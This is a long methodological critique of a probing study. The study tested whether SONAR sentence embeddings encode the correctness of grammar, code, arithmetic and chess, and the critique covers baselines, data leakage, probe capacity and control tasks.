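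To check for such a record, Nellessen trained probes to predict facts about the position, including whether White still had a queen and which side was ahead in pieces. None beat the majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common answer. For instance, if White still has a queen in 70% of games, always answering "yes" is right 70% of the time.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes a chess model trained from scratch on 16 million human games in the same notation. The model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe can recover the board from its activations. Nellessen's method would therefore probably have found a board in SONAR's vector if one were there in the same form. As he notes, the probes could have missed a nonlinear encoding.

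The two models differ in their training task as well as in the amount of chess in their training data. A model must represent where the pieces are to predict the next move, but an autoencoder can copy the moves without doing so. SONAR may therefore have failed because its training data contained too little chess or because its task didn't require it to represent the board.

### The decoder efficiency hypothesis

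Nellessen mainly explains the results with the compression argument from the previous section. The best support for this explanation is that the decoder could use a record of whether the text is valid. The decoder writes each token by combining the vector with what it has learned about ordinary text. That knowledge makes "The dog chased the ball" easier to reproduce and "Ball the chased dog the" harder. If the vector marked a text as irregular, the decoder could rely less on ordinary word order and copy the text more accurately. This would help only if the training included irregular text to copy.

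If the hypothesis is right, SONAR should rebuild valid texts more accurately than invalid ones of the same length and vocabulary, and the difference should be larger for code and grammar than for chess. The most direct test would be to compare reconstruction error on valid and invalid texts, but Nellessen did not measure it.

In the companion study, SONAR perfectly copied meaningless strings, such as one word in a row of underscores, and began to make mistakes only above about 30 tokens. But when the author edited an embedding to put a noun where a verb belonged, the decoder wrote a verb. The decoder evidently favours valid text, even though it can reproduce short invalid text.

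A rough calculation also suggests that SONAR has room to spare for short sentences. In the discussion below *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, its author reports that decoding began to fail when the added random noise was about half as long as the vector itself. The squared length of the vector is then four times that of the noise, and Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives a ceiling on what the vector can reliably carry:

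1,024 × ½ × log2(1 + 4) ≈ 1,190 bits

*No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes the translation model that SONAR started from, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. An arbitrary token therefore takes about 18 bits, and the ceiling is about 66 such tokens. The noise test was informal, and a real encoder will fall short of the ceiling. Still, a jumbled ten-word sentence should fit comfortably, so an encoder would have little need to use grammar to save space.

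The probe results only partly fit the hypothesis. Probes did better on grammar than on addition, as the compression argument predicts, but the results for subtraction, multiplication and chess do not fit as well. If the numbers run from 0 to 99, there are 199 possible sums and 199 possible differences, so an encoder would save as much space by learning to subtract as by learning to add. Learning to multiply would save even more, because there are many more possible answers. Multiplication may be too hard for SONAR to learn, but that is a less convincing explanation for subtraction. The rules of chess exclude most of the moves that the notation can express, so an encoder that knew them would save a lot of space on every game.

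### Frequency in the training data

Nellessen's other explanation is that probes can detect correctness where SONAR saw plenty of similar text in training. In his view, language and code were common, arithmetic was less common and chess notation was rare. If so, the efficiency hypothesis could still hold, because a rule saves space only on the texts it applies to. Chess rules might save many bits per game and still not be worth learning if the training data contains hardly any games.

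Frequency could also produce the results without compression. An encoder that has processed millions of ordinary sentences may represent familiar and unfamiliar patterns differently, and the probe may be detecting unfamiliarity. In that case, the probe should tend to classify rare but valid texts as incorrect and common mistakes as correct. Familiar sums such as 2 + 2 should be easier to classify than sums such as 47 + 38. The two humps among the true sums would fit this explanation if the accepted sums were the more familiar ones, but Nellessen does not break them down.

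If frequency matters much, the grammar probe should do better in languages with more training data, which is easy to test. *No Language Left Behind* describes a sample of its data, meant to be representative, in which the largest language pair has 186 million examples and the smallest 40,000. That range should be wide enough to reveal the effect.

Code is the biggest problem for this explanation. Duquenne and colleagues trained SONAR on the same pairs of translated sentences as the earlier translation model. The pairs came from human translators, machine translation, and automatic searches for matching sentences. The corpora that *No Language Left Behind* names include film subtitles and the Bible. Python functions are probably scarce in such data, and Nellessen gives no count to support his view that SONAR saw a lot of code. Yet code scored higher than grammar, so either frequency does not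 drive the ranking or the code probe was detecting something other than validity.

### Missing measurements and later work

Nellessen does not report how many examples he used, and the reliability of the ranking depends on that number. The three-point gap between code and grammar would be slightly smaller than its standard error with 100 test examples per task, but about three standard errors, and probably real, with 1,000. A logistic regression on 1,024 numbers can separate almost any 1,025 examples perfectly, whatever their labels, so the 80% training score on addition weakly suggests that Nellessen either had more training examples than that or restrained the probe, for instance with a penalty on large weights.

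He also doesn't explain how he divided the examples into training and test sets. For grammar, it matters whether a sentence and its jumbled version could end up in different sets.

The study's only baseline is the majority-class comparison for the chess board. A classifier that sees only pairs of neighbouring words might do well on fully jumbled sentences, since jumbling breaks up most of the usual pairs. Text length is another obvious baseline to test. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that one entry of the SONAR embedding tracks text length almost linearly, with a correlation of −0.956 over 790 texts. (The paper gives the embedding 768 entries instead of 1,024, so its version of the model may differ.) If the broken functions were on average longer or shorter than the working ones, a linear probe could use this entry to tell them apart. Length is much less likely to explain the grammar result, because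 jumbling leaves the number of words unchanged.

Nellessen did not probe an untrained encoder either. Conneau and colleagues found that one encoder with random weights detected swapped words almost as well as its trained version, so we can't tell from the 93% alone how much SONAR's training contributed.

He planned to test whether the probes generalised from one domain to another, but he reports transfer only between languages. The directions for grammar, code and addition may therefore be three unrelated properties, each correlated with correctness in its own dataset. The study provides no direct evidence that SONAR represents correctness as a single property.

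Nellessen acknowledges that he had only a week and two methods, that linear probes can pick up spurious patterns, and that failing to find a signal does not prove its absence. He did not test logical reasoning or factual accuracy. He also published the failures on subtraction, multiplication and chess, which makes the study more useful than the high code and grammar scores alone would have been.

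As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication. Pochinkov and Darmawan (2025), in *SONAR SAEs*, released sparse autoencoders for SONAR. These networks are trained to rebuild SONAR's embeddings from a few active features at a time, and the largest uses 64 of its 131,072 features for each embedding. Researchers could look for features that respond to broken code or jumbled sentences without first fitting a probe, but they would still need labelled examples to recognise them.

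Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, come closer to the decoder efficiency hypothesis. They found that some entries of the SONAR embedding are sensitive to perturbations and can indicate that decoding has failed. They also built a detector for these failures that checks whether repeated encoding and decoding gives consistent results. The detector finds faults in SONAR's output, not in the input text, but running it on matched pairs of valid and jumbled sentences would show whether SONAR has more trouble with the jumbled ones.

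## Could the test examples give the answer away?

Nellessen made the incorrect texts by jumbling words, choosing random answers, breaking functions and inserting illegal moves. Each operation changes more than correctness, so a probe can score well by detecting another change that most of the incorrect texts share.

A surface baseline, which uses simple counts from the text instead of the embedding, measures how much the texts give the answer away. Matched pairs, in which each incorrect text is built from the same parts as a correct one, remove these clues. It is worth using both, because a baseline covers only the features that somebody thought to count.

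### Traces of jumbling, breaking and illegal moves

A ten-word sentence has nine pairs of neighbouring words. After a random shuffle, each pair has a one-in-ten chance of staying together in the same order, so shuffling breaks about eight of the nine on average. Most of the new pairs, such as "chased dog" or "dog the", are rare in English. The swapped-word task of Conneau and colleagues breaks at most three pairs per sentence, and their word-pair baseline still reached 63.8%. On fully shuffled sentences, such a baseline could plausibly come close to Nellessen's 93%.

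For a fair comparison, the baseline should take its pair frequencies from a large collection of ordinary text, because SONAR's encoder was trained on one. A few hundred training sentences contain too few pairs to show which ones are rare. Jumbling may also have left capital letters or full stops in odd places. Nellessen does not mention removing these cues, and a baseline could detect them from the first and last characters of each sentence.

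The broken functions may share telltale strings. If no working function divides by zero, a rule that rejects every function containing "/ 0" makes no mistakes on the working ones. With equal numbers of both classes, its accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of broken functions that contain the string)

A short list of such strings would have to cover 92% of the broken functions to match the probe's 96%. This is plausible if the functions are simple and fail in only a few ways. The right baseline is a logistic regression on text length and counts of short character strings.

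An illegal chess move can also make the text unusual, for example when a pawn advances two squares from its starting position for the second time. Such weak cues can add up over a game. Suppose each illegal move shifts the probe's score by 0.3 standard deviations and the scores follow a normal distribution. The probe would then be 56% accurate on games with one illegal move, 77% with five and 93% with ten. The test games should therefore contain only one illegal move each. A baseline for chess would count moves and pairs of consecutive moves.

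The sets of four texts below would remove most of these cues.

| Dataset | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | The dog near the house barks | The dogs near the house barks |
| | The dogs near the house bark | The dog near the house bark |
| Addition | 3 + 4 is 7 | 3 + 4 is 9 |
| | 3 + 6 is 9 | 3 + 6 is 7 |
| Python | x, y = 0, 4; print(x / y) | x, y = 4, 0; print(x / y) |
| | x, y = 4, 0; print(y / x) | x, y = 0, 4; print(y / x) |
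| Chess | 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 | 1. a4 e5 2. Bc4 |
| | 1. a4 e5 2. Ra3 | 1. e4 e5 2. Ra3 |

(In the chess games, White's bishop can reach c4 only after the e-pawn has moved, and the rook can reach a3 only after the a-pawn has moved.)

Within each set, every word, number or move appears equally often in the two columns, and so does every pair of neighbours. A linear classifier that uses these counts adds up a contribution from each part of the text, so

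score(correct 1) + score(correct 2) = score(incorrect 1) + score(incorrect 2)

If both correct texts scored above the threshold and both incorrect ones below it, the left side would be larger than the right. The classifier must therefore get at least one of the four texts wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. The same limit applies to a linear probe if the embedding only adds up contributions from the parts. A probe that clearly beats 75% on many new sets would show that the encoder does more than add up these contributions, although an untrained encoder might do some of this too.

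Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, built matched pairs of correct and incorrect programs to study the hidden states of four language models. They made one small edit to each correct solution to a programming task, such as changing a + b to a − b, and kept the edited program only if it failed the task's tests. This left 27,928 programs for BigCodeBench, the larger of their two benchmarks. Their generator also applied a filter that Nellessen's functions did not have. It checked data types and blocked edits such as subtracting one string from another, because the resulting crash would be too obvious a fault.

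A direction fitted to these pairs reached 83.3% on held-out pairs from the same benchmark. But even pairs that differ by one edit can contain giveaways. The most common edit, about 31% of the total, deleted a statement, which made the program shorter. Other edits left odd code such as "if True".

Ribeiro and colleagues had another language model rewrite the broken programs, without changing how they failed, to guard against surface cues. Accuracy hardly changed (81.7%), and they concluded that the direction does not seem to depend on surface features such as variable names. But they rewrote only the broken programs, so the style of the rewriting may be a cue. Rewriting the correct programs in the same way would remove that cue. The direction fitted to one-edit pairs also did no better than guessing when used to pick the correct program from four candidate solutions, which is another reason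 for caution.

### Rough size is enough for 76% on addition

The addition probe could score 76% without exact arithmetic. Nellessen describes the false answers only as random numbers, so this report's own calculation, which follows, assumes that X and Y are equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, false answers are equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 198, and half the sentences are true.

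Take a rule that accepts "The result of X + Y is Z" whenever Z is within 50 of the true sum. It accepts every true sentence. For sums from 50 to 148, 101 of the 199 possible answers are close enough for the rule to accept them. There are fewer for sums near the ends of the range. If the sum is 10, for example, the rule accepts only the 61 answers from 0 to 60. Weighting each sum by how often it occurs gives an average of 96.6 accepted answers, so

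false sentences accepted = 96.6 / 199 ≈ 48.5%

accuracy = ½ × 100% + ½ × 51.5% ≈ 75.7%

This rounds to the reported 76%. A tolerance of 25 would give 87%, and a tolerance of 10 would give 95%. If the probe does rely on rough size, its estimate has a margin of error of about a quarter of the whole range.

A linear probe can apply the rule only if the encoder has compared the answer with the sum, at least roughly. If the embedding stored only the sizes of the three numbers, logistic regression would find no useful boundary. The reported score is therefore evidence that the embedding contains more than the three sizes, but not that it contains the exact sum.

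Part of the extra information may come from the answer alone. Sums of two random numbers cluster around 99, while the false answers are assumed to be spread evenly. A classifier that never sees X or Y and accepts any answer from 50 to 148 would be right 62% of the time. It would also reject about a quarter of the true sums, whereas the first rule never rejects a true sum. Nellessen's probe rejected some true sums, so it may have used this cue. Creating the false sentences by swapping true answers between sums would remove the cue, because both classes would then contain the same answers.

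Near-miss errors would show whether the probe relies on rough size or exact arithmetic. If every false answer is the true sum plus or minus 1, a rule that checks only rough size accepts everything, and its accuracy drops to 50%. A probe that detects whether the sum is exactly right would not be affected. But errors of 1 add a new cue. In a true sentence, X + Y and Z are both even or both odd, and an error of 1 always breaks this match. The test should also include errors of 2, which keep the match, and errors of 10, which keep the last digit the same.

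Rough size explains the results for the other operations less well. Like sums, differences between two numbers from 0 to 99 have 199 possible values and cluster in the middle. With false answers spread evenly over that range, the same tolerance again gives a score of 75.7%. Perhaps SONAR's encoder compares sums but not differences. That would explain a score of about 50%, but not one below chance.

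### Leakage between training and test sets

How Nellessen split the examples between training and testing may also have affected the scores. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the labels that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They found reports of it affecting 294 papers in 17 fields.

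Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage in three groups. In one group, the training and test sets are not cleanly separated. In another, the model uses features it should not have. In the third, the test set does not represent the cases the scientific claim is about.

Telltale strings in code resemble leakage from illegitimate features. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Random answers to sums are more like an unrepresentative test set, because few of them are near misses. In one autism study, the researchers similarly left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and this probably made their accuracy look better than it was.

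When training and test sets are poorly separated, duplicates are often the cause. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) found exact copies of training examples in the test sets of 17 of the 128 datasets in a standard archive for classifying time series. In one dataset, 37% of the test examples were copies. If a collection contains duplicates, splitting it at random is likely to put copies in both sets. In *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a study of product recognition, a random split of shop photographs left 60.5% of the test images with an identical copy in the training set.

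A probe scores higher when test examples have copies with the same label in the training set. If 60% of the test functions in the SONAR study had such a copy, a probe could recognize those and guess the rest, reaching 60% + ½ × 40% = 80% accuracy without any signal for validity. Short functions that all print "Hello World" could easily contain this many repeats. *Scoring, Not Learning* grouped duplicates before splitting the data and kept each group on one side of the split. A later audit found near-identical training images for at most 0.9% of the test images.

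A search for exact duplicates will miss two functions from the same template that divide by zero in the same way and differ only in a variable name, but they affect the score much as exact duplicates do. Kapoor and Narayanan classify such cases as non-independence, and their example is a study with the same patient in both the training and test sets. For code, avoiding this means keeping all functions from one template in the same set, so that the test functions fail in ways the probe has not seen.

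### How a split pair can push accuracy below chance

When near-identical examples have opposite labels, splitting them between training and test lowers the score instead. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an imaginary brain-imaging experiment. A person completes two conditions, A and B, in each of four runs. The condition has no effect on the measurement, which is always 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, to cancel out the effect of order.

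We then train a classifier on three of the runs and test it on the fourth. If A came first in the held-out run, B came first in two of the three training runs, so the training measurements are 10, 20 and 20 for A and 20, 10 and 10 for B. The classifier learns to label high values as A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0%. This is because the order was balanced over the whole experiment but not within each training set. Görgen and colleagues mention that a similar problem arises when researchers put patients and their matched controls in different sets.

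The sets of four texts in the table would have this problem if a random split broke them up. If "The dog near the house barks" is held out, "dog" and "barks" each appear only in an incorrect sentence in the remaining three, so a classifier that counts words would label the held-out sentence incorrect. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) describes the same effect in three datasets. A simple classifier did better than chance on the training data but misclassified every example when that example was held out. Researchers who use matched texts therefore need to keep each set together when they split the data.

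This may be what happened with subtraction and multiplication, if each problem came with a right and a wrong answer and the probe, having memorised one, gave the other the same label. (Training a probe on random labels shows how easily it memorises.)

With a random 80/20 split, about 80% of the test sentences have their partner in the training set. If the probe always repeats the partner's label and guesses the rest, its accuracy is only 10%. If it repeats the label in 60% of those cases and gives the right one in the other 40%, the result is

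accuracy = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42%

This is only one possible explanation. The problems may not have come in pairs, and a random wrong answer may change the embedding too much for the probe to confuse the two sentences. If he built the addition data the same way, the addition signal would also have to be strong enough to outweigh the effect. Rerunning the probes with each pair kept together would be a simple test of this explanation. If split pairs were the cause, the scores for subtraction and multiplication should rise to about 50%.

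Nellessen created the grammar examples in pairs by jumbling each grammatical sentence. If the random split separated some pairs, this would have lowered the score, so it cannot explain the 93%. The unusual word pairs are a much more serious concern for that result.

### Removing the effect of length

Researchers can't always build matched texts. For example, the task descriptions in a programming benchmark vary in length, and length may help predict whether a model will solve a task. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Carlo Di Cicco dealt with this through residualisation, which subtracts from each entry of a vector the part that can be predicted linearly from another variable.

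The probe in that study predicted success from a hidden state of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, before the model had written any code. The hidden state has 2,560 entries. For each entry h, Di Cicco used the training tasks to fit a straight line that predicts h from the prompt length L, then subtracted the prediction:

residual = h − (α + β × L)

For instance, if the line for an entry starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.002 per token, it predicts 1.3 for a 400-token prompt. If the actual value is 1.7, the probe receives the difference, 0.4.

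The current version of the paper reports these AUCs, averaged over 50 random splits (earlier versions give different figures):

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state after residualisation | 0.842 |
| Prompt length only | 0.657 |

Length predicts success to some extent, but removing its linear effect lowers the probe's score by only 0.039. The baseline could have missed a nonlinear relationship between length and success, so Di Cicco also gave length to three nonlinear classifiers, none of which scored above 0.657.

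Di Cicco also avoided several kinds of leakage. He fitted the lines on the training tasks only, because using the test tasks would have let information about them into the probe's inputs. *Family lexicon*, a study of brain recordings, takes the same precaution when removing the effect of name length. Di Cicco chose among the network's eight layers by cross-validation within the training tasks, because picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result. Each task contributed only one attempt, so no task could appear in both the training and test sets.

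This is a good control for length, but other features of the tasks could also give the answer away. The benchmark sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard, and a baseline using these three labels would have been a natural addition. The topic of the task or particular words in its description might also predict success. If so, the probe could be detecting how hard such tasks usually are, even after residualisation. On the other hand, if harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, subtracting the effect of length also removes some real information about difficulty.

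The same method would be easy to apply to SONAR's code result. Subtracting a straight-line fit on length would remove about 91% of the variation in the embedding entry that reportedly tracks text length, so the probe could make little use of that entry to detect length. But the method requires working and broken functions to overlap in length. If every broken function were longer than every working one, length and correctness would be nearly the same variable in the data, and subtracting the effect of length would also remove most of the signal for correctness.

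## Could the probe have learned the distinction itself?

Even with perfectly matched texts, a probe could learn part of the distinction from its labels. Nellessen's logistic regression had 1,025 adjustable numbers (the weights and the constant), which is enough to fit many meaningless patterns.

### How many arbitrary labels a linear probe can fit

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. Let C(n, m) be the number of labellings of n points that a probe with m adjustable numbers can fit without a single error. A proof in Orhan's *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (2014) adds the points one at a time. If a boundary that fits the old labels can pass exactly through the new point, a nudge either way gives that point either label, so one labelling becomes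 two. Otherwise only one label will do. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so C(n, m − 1) of the old labellings double:

C(n + 1, m) = C(n, m) + C(n, m − 1)

Repeating this step gives

C(n, m) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose m−1)]

A straight line in a plane has three adjustable numbers, so by the formula it can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, no line can fit the two labellings that put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

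The share of all labellings of n embeddings that a probe with m weights can fit equals the chance of getting at most m − 1 heads in n − 1 coin tosses. When n is twice m, this is exactly one half, so Cover put the capacity of a linear classifier at two examples per weight. A probe on SONAR embeddings has 1,025 weights, which puts the halfway point at 2,050 examples. The share falls steeply around that point, from more than 99.9% for 1,900 embeddings to about 87% for 2,000 and less than 0.1% for 2,200. A perfect training score on a thousand sentences would therefore be no evidence that the embeddings encode correctness, because the probe could fit any labelling of that many sentences.

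The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning no special alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, a 2026 paper, notes that a probe can fit fewer labellings when this assumption fails, though the exact number is harder to work out. Sentences from a single template may well violate the assumption. If the embeddings of Nellessen's sums varied along only 50 directions, the halfway point would fall from 2,050 examples to 102. This is one possible explanation for the training score of only 80% on addition.

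### What a score on new examples settles

The standard protection is to test the probe on examples that it did not train on. Cover's work also shows why this is a serious test. He called a new point ambiguous if some of the boundaries that fit the training labels put it in one class and some put it in the other. After a perfect fit to 2,000 arbitrary labels in 1,024 dimensions, his formula makes about 99% of new points ambiguous. With 10,000 training points, where a perfect fit to arbitrary labels is almost impossible to begin with, the figure would be 11%. (Cover left out two things that help real classifiers, namely that members of a class tend to cluster and that training tends to place the boundary midway between the classes.)

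If the labels were arbitrary, then, a probe would get about half of the new examples right. A score of 93% means that the embeddings and the labels share some regularity, provided that the test set is large enough and free of leakage. For the addition probe, with 100 test sentences, the sampling error would be

standard error = √(0.76 × 0.24 / 100) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

95% interval ≈ 76 ± 1.96 × 4.3, or roughly 68% to 84%

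With 1,000 sentences, the interval narrows to between 73% and 79%. Either way, 76% is well above chance. The interval accounts only for random sampling of the test sentences, not for the choice of training sentences or any flaw in how Nellessen built them.

Held-out accuracy does not show whether the encoder or the probe learned the distinction. Suppose the embedding records which words a sentence contains and roughly where each one appears, but nothing about grammar. From a few hundred labelled examples, a logistic regression could learn that English sentences seldom begin with "chased" or end with "the", and this would work on new sentences too. The probe would then have learned this fact about English from the labels, using only the encoder's record of the text. A probe with hidden layers could even learn to add from a record of the digits.

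### Control tasks and selectivity

To test this, Hewitt and Liang gave the same kind of probe a task that the representation cannot have learned. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads each word's vector and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, it was labelled an adverb in every sentence, whatever its role. They then relabelled the whole corpus with these tags and trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors.

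The random tags have no connection to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Words that never occur in the training sentences set a ceiling, since their tags are unguessable. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang took their vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word in its context. The results are percentages:

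| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large one does nearly as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence of what ELMo has learned. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on the control. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

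Two representations can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there rely on it more.

These numbers do not carry over to SONAR directly. The linear probe here had 45 outputs and about 46,000 weights, and it trained on some 950,000 words. Nellessen's probe had far less capacity to memorise. Still, 71.2% on random tags is high for a linear probe, so linearity alone does not rule out that the probe learned the distinction itself.

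Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls but object to this one. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for the control just memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. This makes the control a poor match for the real task. A probe could have misleadingly high selectivity because it is bad at memorising words but good at working out grammar from context.

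*Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a language model by querying it through prompts. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Although the tags are random, each is determined by the word's identity, which is in the representation and is easier to look up in some representations than in others.

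### Charging the probe for the examples it needs

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of effort. In its setup, Alice has a set of texts and their labels, Bob has only the texts, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Any regularity that connects the representations to the labels shortens the message, but Bob also has to learn the regularity, which takes additional bits.

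In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, Alice first sends a small block of labels uncompressed. She and the receiver each train the same probe on that block. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to compress the next block, and both retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this until all the labels are sent. Each compressed label takes −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it.

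Take 1,000 balanced labels, sent in blocks that end at 100, 500 and 1,000. The first 100 labels cost 100 bits. Suppose two probes both end up at 90% accuracy with well-judged confidence, which costs 0.47 bits per label. One gets there after 100 examples, while the other is still guessing at that point and needs 500:

early learner: 100 + 400 × 0.47 + 500 × 0.47 = 523 bits

late learner: 100 + 400 × 1 + 500 × 0.47 = 735 bits

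Their final accuracy is identical. The 212-bit difference comes from the extra examples needed to reach it. Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, would not reflect this difference, because it depends only on the best probe in the family and not on how many examples it takes to find that probe.

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with a probe of two hidden layers. Layer 0 of ELMo computes a vector for each word without using the neighbouring words.

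| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, real tags (thousand bits) | Code, random tags (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags take nearly twice as many bits to encode because the probe has to learn them one word at a time. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. By their count, accuracy led to the wrong conclusion in eight of them and code length in none.

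Their other method penalizes the size of the probe instead, pruning units it doesn't need. On layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones. The two methods agreed closely, which is reassuring. But neither guards against giveaways in the test examples, because a probe can easily learn a telltale string, and the resulting code would be very short.

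### A control task is not a permutation test

Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. That description also fits a permutation test, which serves a different purpose.

In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels across individual examples, retrains the probe, measures its accuracy on held-out examples, and repeats this many times. If none of 999 shuffled runs reaches the accuracy obtained with the real labels, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. This rules out luck, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity. The shuffled labels of the test examples have no connection to anything in the training set, so even a probe that can memorise every training example will score about 50%. Subtracting this 50% from the real accuracy and calling the difference selectivity would make every powerful probe look selective.

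In a control task, each word keeps its random label in both the training and test sets, so a probe can score well by memorising word labels. The result shows how much a probe can achieve this way, but not whether its score on the real task could be luck.

Researchers can also restrict the shuffle to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control, following Hewitt and Liang, gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This preserves the success rate at each position, so a probe that reads only position should do equally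 well on real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

How researchers shuffle labels also matters when the same function appears in both the training and test sets. Shuffling the two copies' labels separately removes the leak from the control, which makes the real score look more impressive than it should. Giving both copies the same shuffled label preserves the leak.

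### Changing what a program means

Random labels are a poor control for a probe that computes something rule-based, such as the result of running a program. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control whose labels follow different rules instead of being random.

Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version has five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and put five pairs of grids before each program, with each pair showing the world before and after the program ran. They then trained a language model with 350 million parameters to predict the next token of this text. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for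 92.4% of new sets of grids. The text never included the grids from partway through a program.

Probes then used the model's hidden states as it wrote each program to predict which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting point and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe scored 63.2%, the geometric mean of its accuracies on the three predictions.

The hidden states might hold only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might learn from its labels what those instructions do. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the hidden states but changed what the instructions mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the other, all five instructions change: "turn right" moves the robot forward, "move" turns it left, picking up a marker turns it right, and so on. They traced every program under the new rules and trained new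 probes to predict the resulting program states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states hold only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the original rules and either new set about equally well.

| Probe | Original meaning | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

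Probes always scored higher on the original meaning than on the swapped one. For the linear probe, the gap also grew as the model got better at writing correct programs. The control was useful early in training, when the model at one point answered everything with nine "pick up marker" instructions. Probes scored well on such monotonous programs, but they scored about as well with left and right swapped, so the gap was close to zero.

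Jin and Rinard's tables suggest two objections. First, changing all five instructions probably makes the task harder for any probe. Under the original rules, two of the five instructions turn the robot, and the two marker instructions don't affect anything the probes predict. Under the new rules, four of the five turn it. Some of the drop in the last column may therefore come from this added difficulty. Second, the gaps are much smaller when left and right are swapped, which avoids the problem because it only produces a mirror image.

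The other objection is that the prompt favours the original meaning. The "after" grids show where the robot ends up under the original rules, so a plain record of the prompt gives the original probe an advantage. Jin and Rinard ran a version with those grids blanked out, feeding in the original programs one instruction at a time. The gap for swapped turns fell to 0.4 points with the linear probe and to 0.2 or less with the others, while the gap for the fully changed rules stayed between 7.0 and 12.5.

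They reply that swapped turns are a very demanding comparison, because a probe can often derive the mirrored path from the original one, and that blank grids are unlike anything in the model's training. Both points are fair, but the gap in the better-matched comparison almost disappears once the prompt stops showing the results, and the gap that remains is in the comparison with harder rules. The experiment is good evidence that the probe did not learn the whole distinction itself in the original set-up, and weaker evidence that the model traces programs by itself.

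It also bears only indirectly on autoencoders. The model had to produce a program from its effects, which rewards knowing what the instructions do. Every program in its training data was correct for its grids, which is clearly indirect supervision.

### Running the tests on SONAR

For the grammar probe, a permutation test should swap labels within each pair of a sentence and its jumbled version. With 100 or more test sentences, the probe's 93% result would pass easily. The test would be more useful for the weak chess signal, which could well be due to chance.

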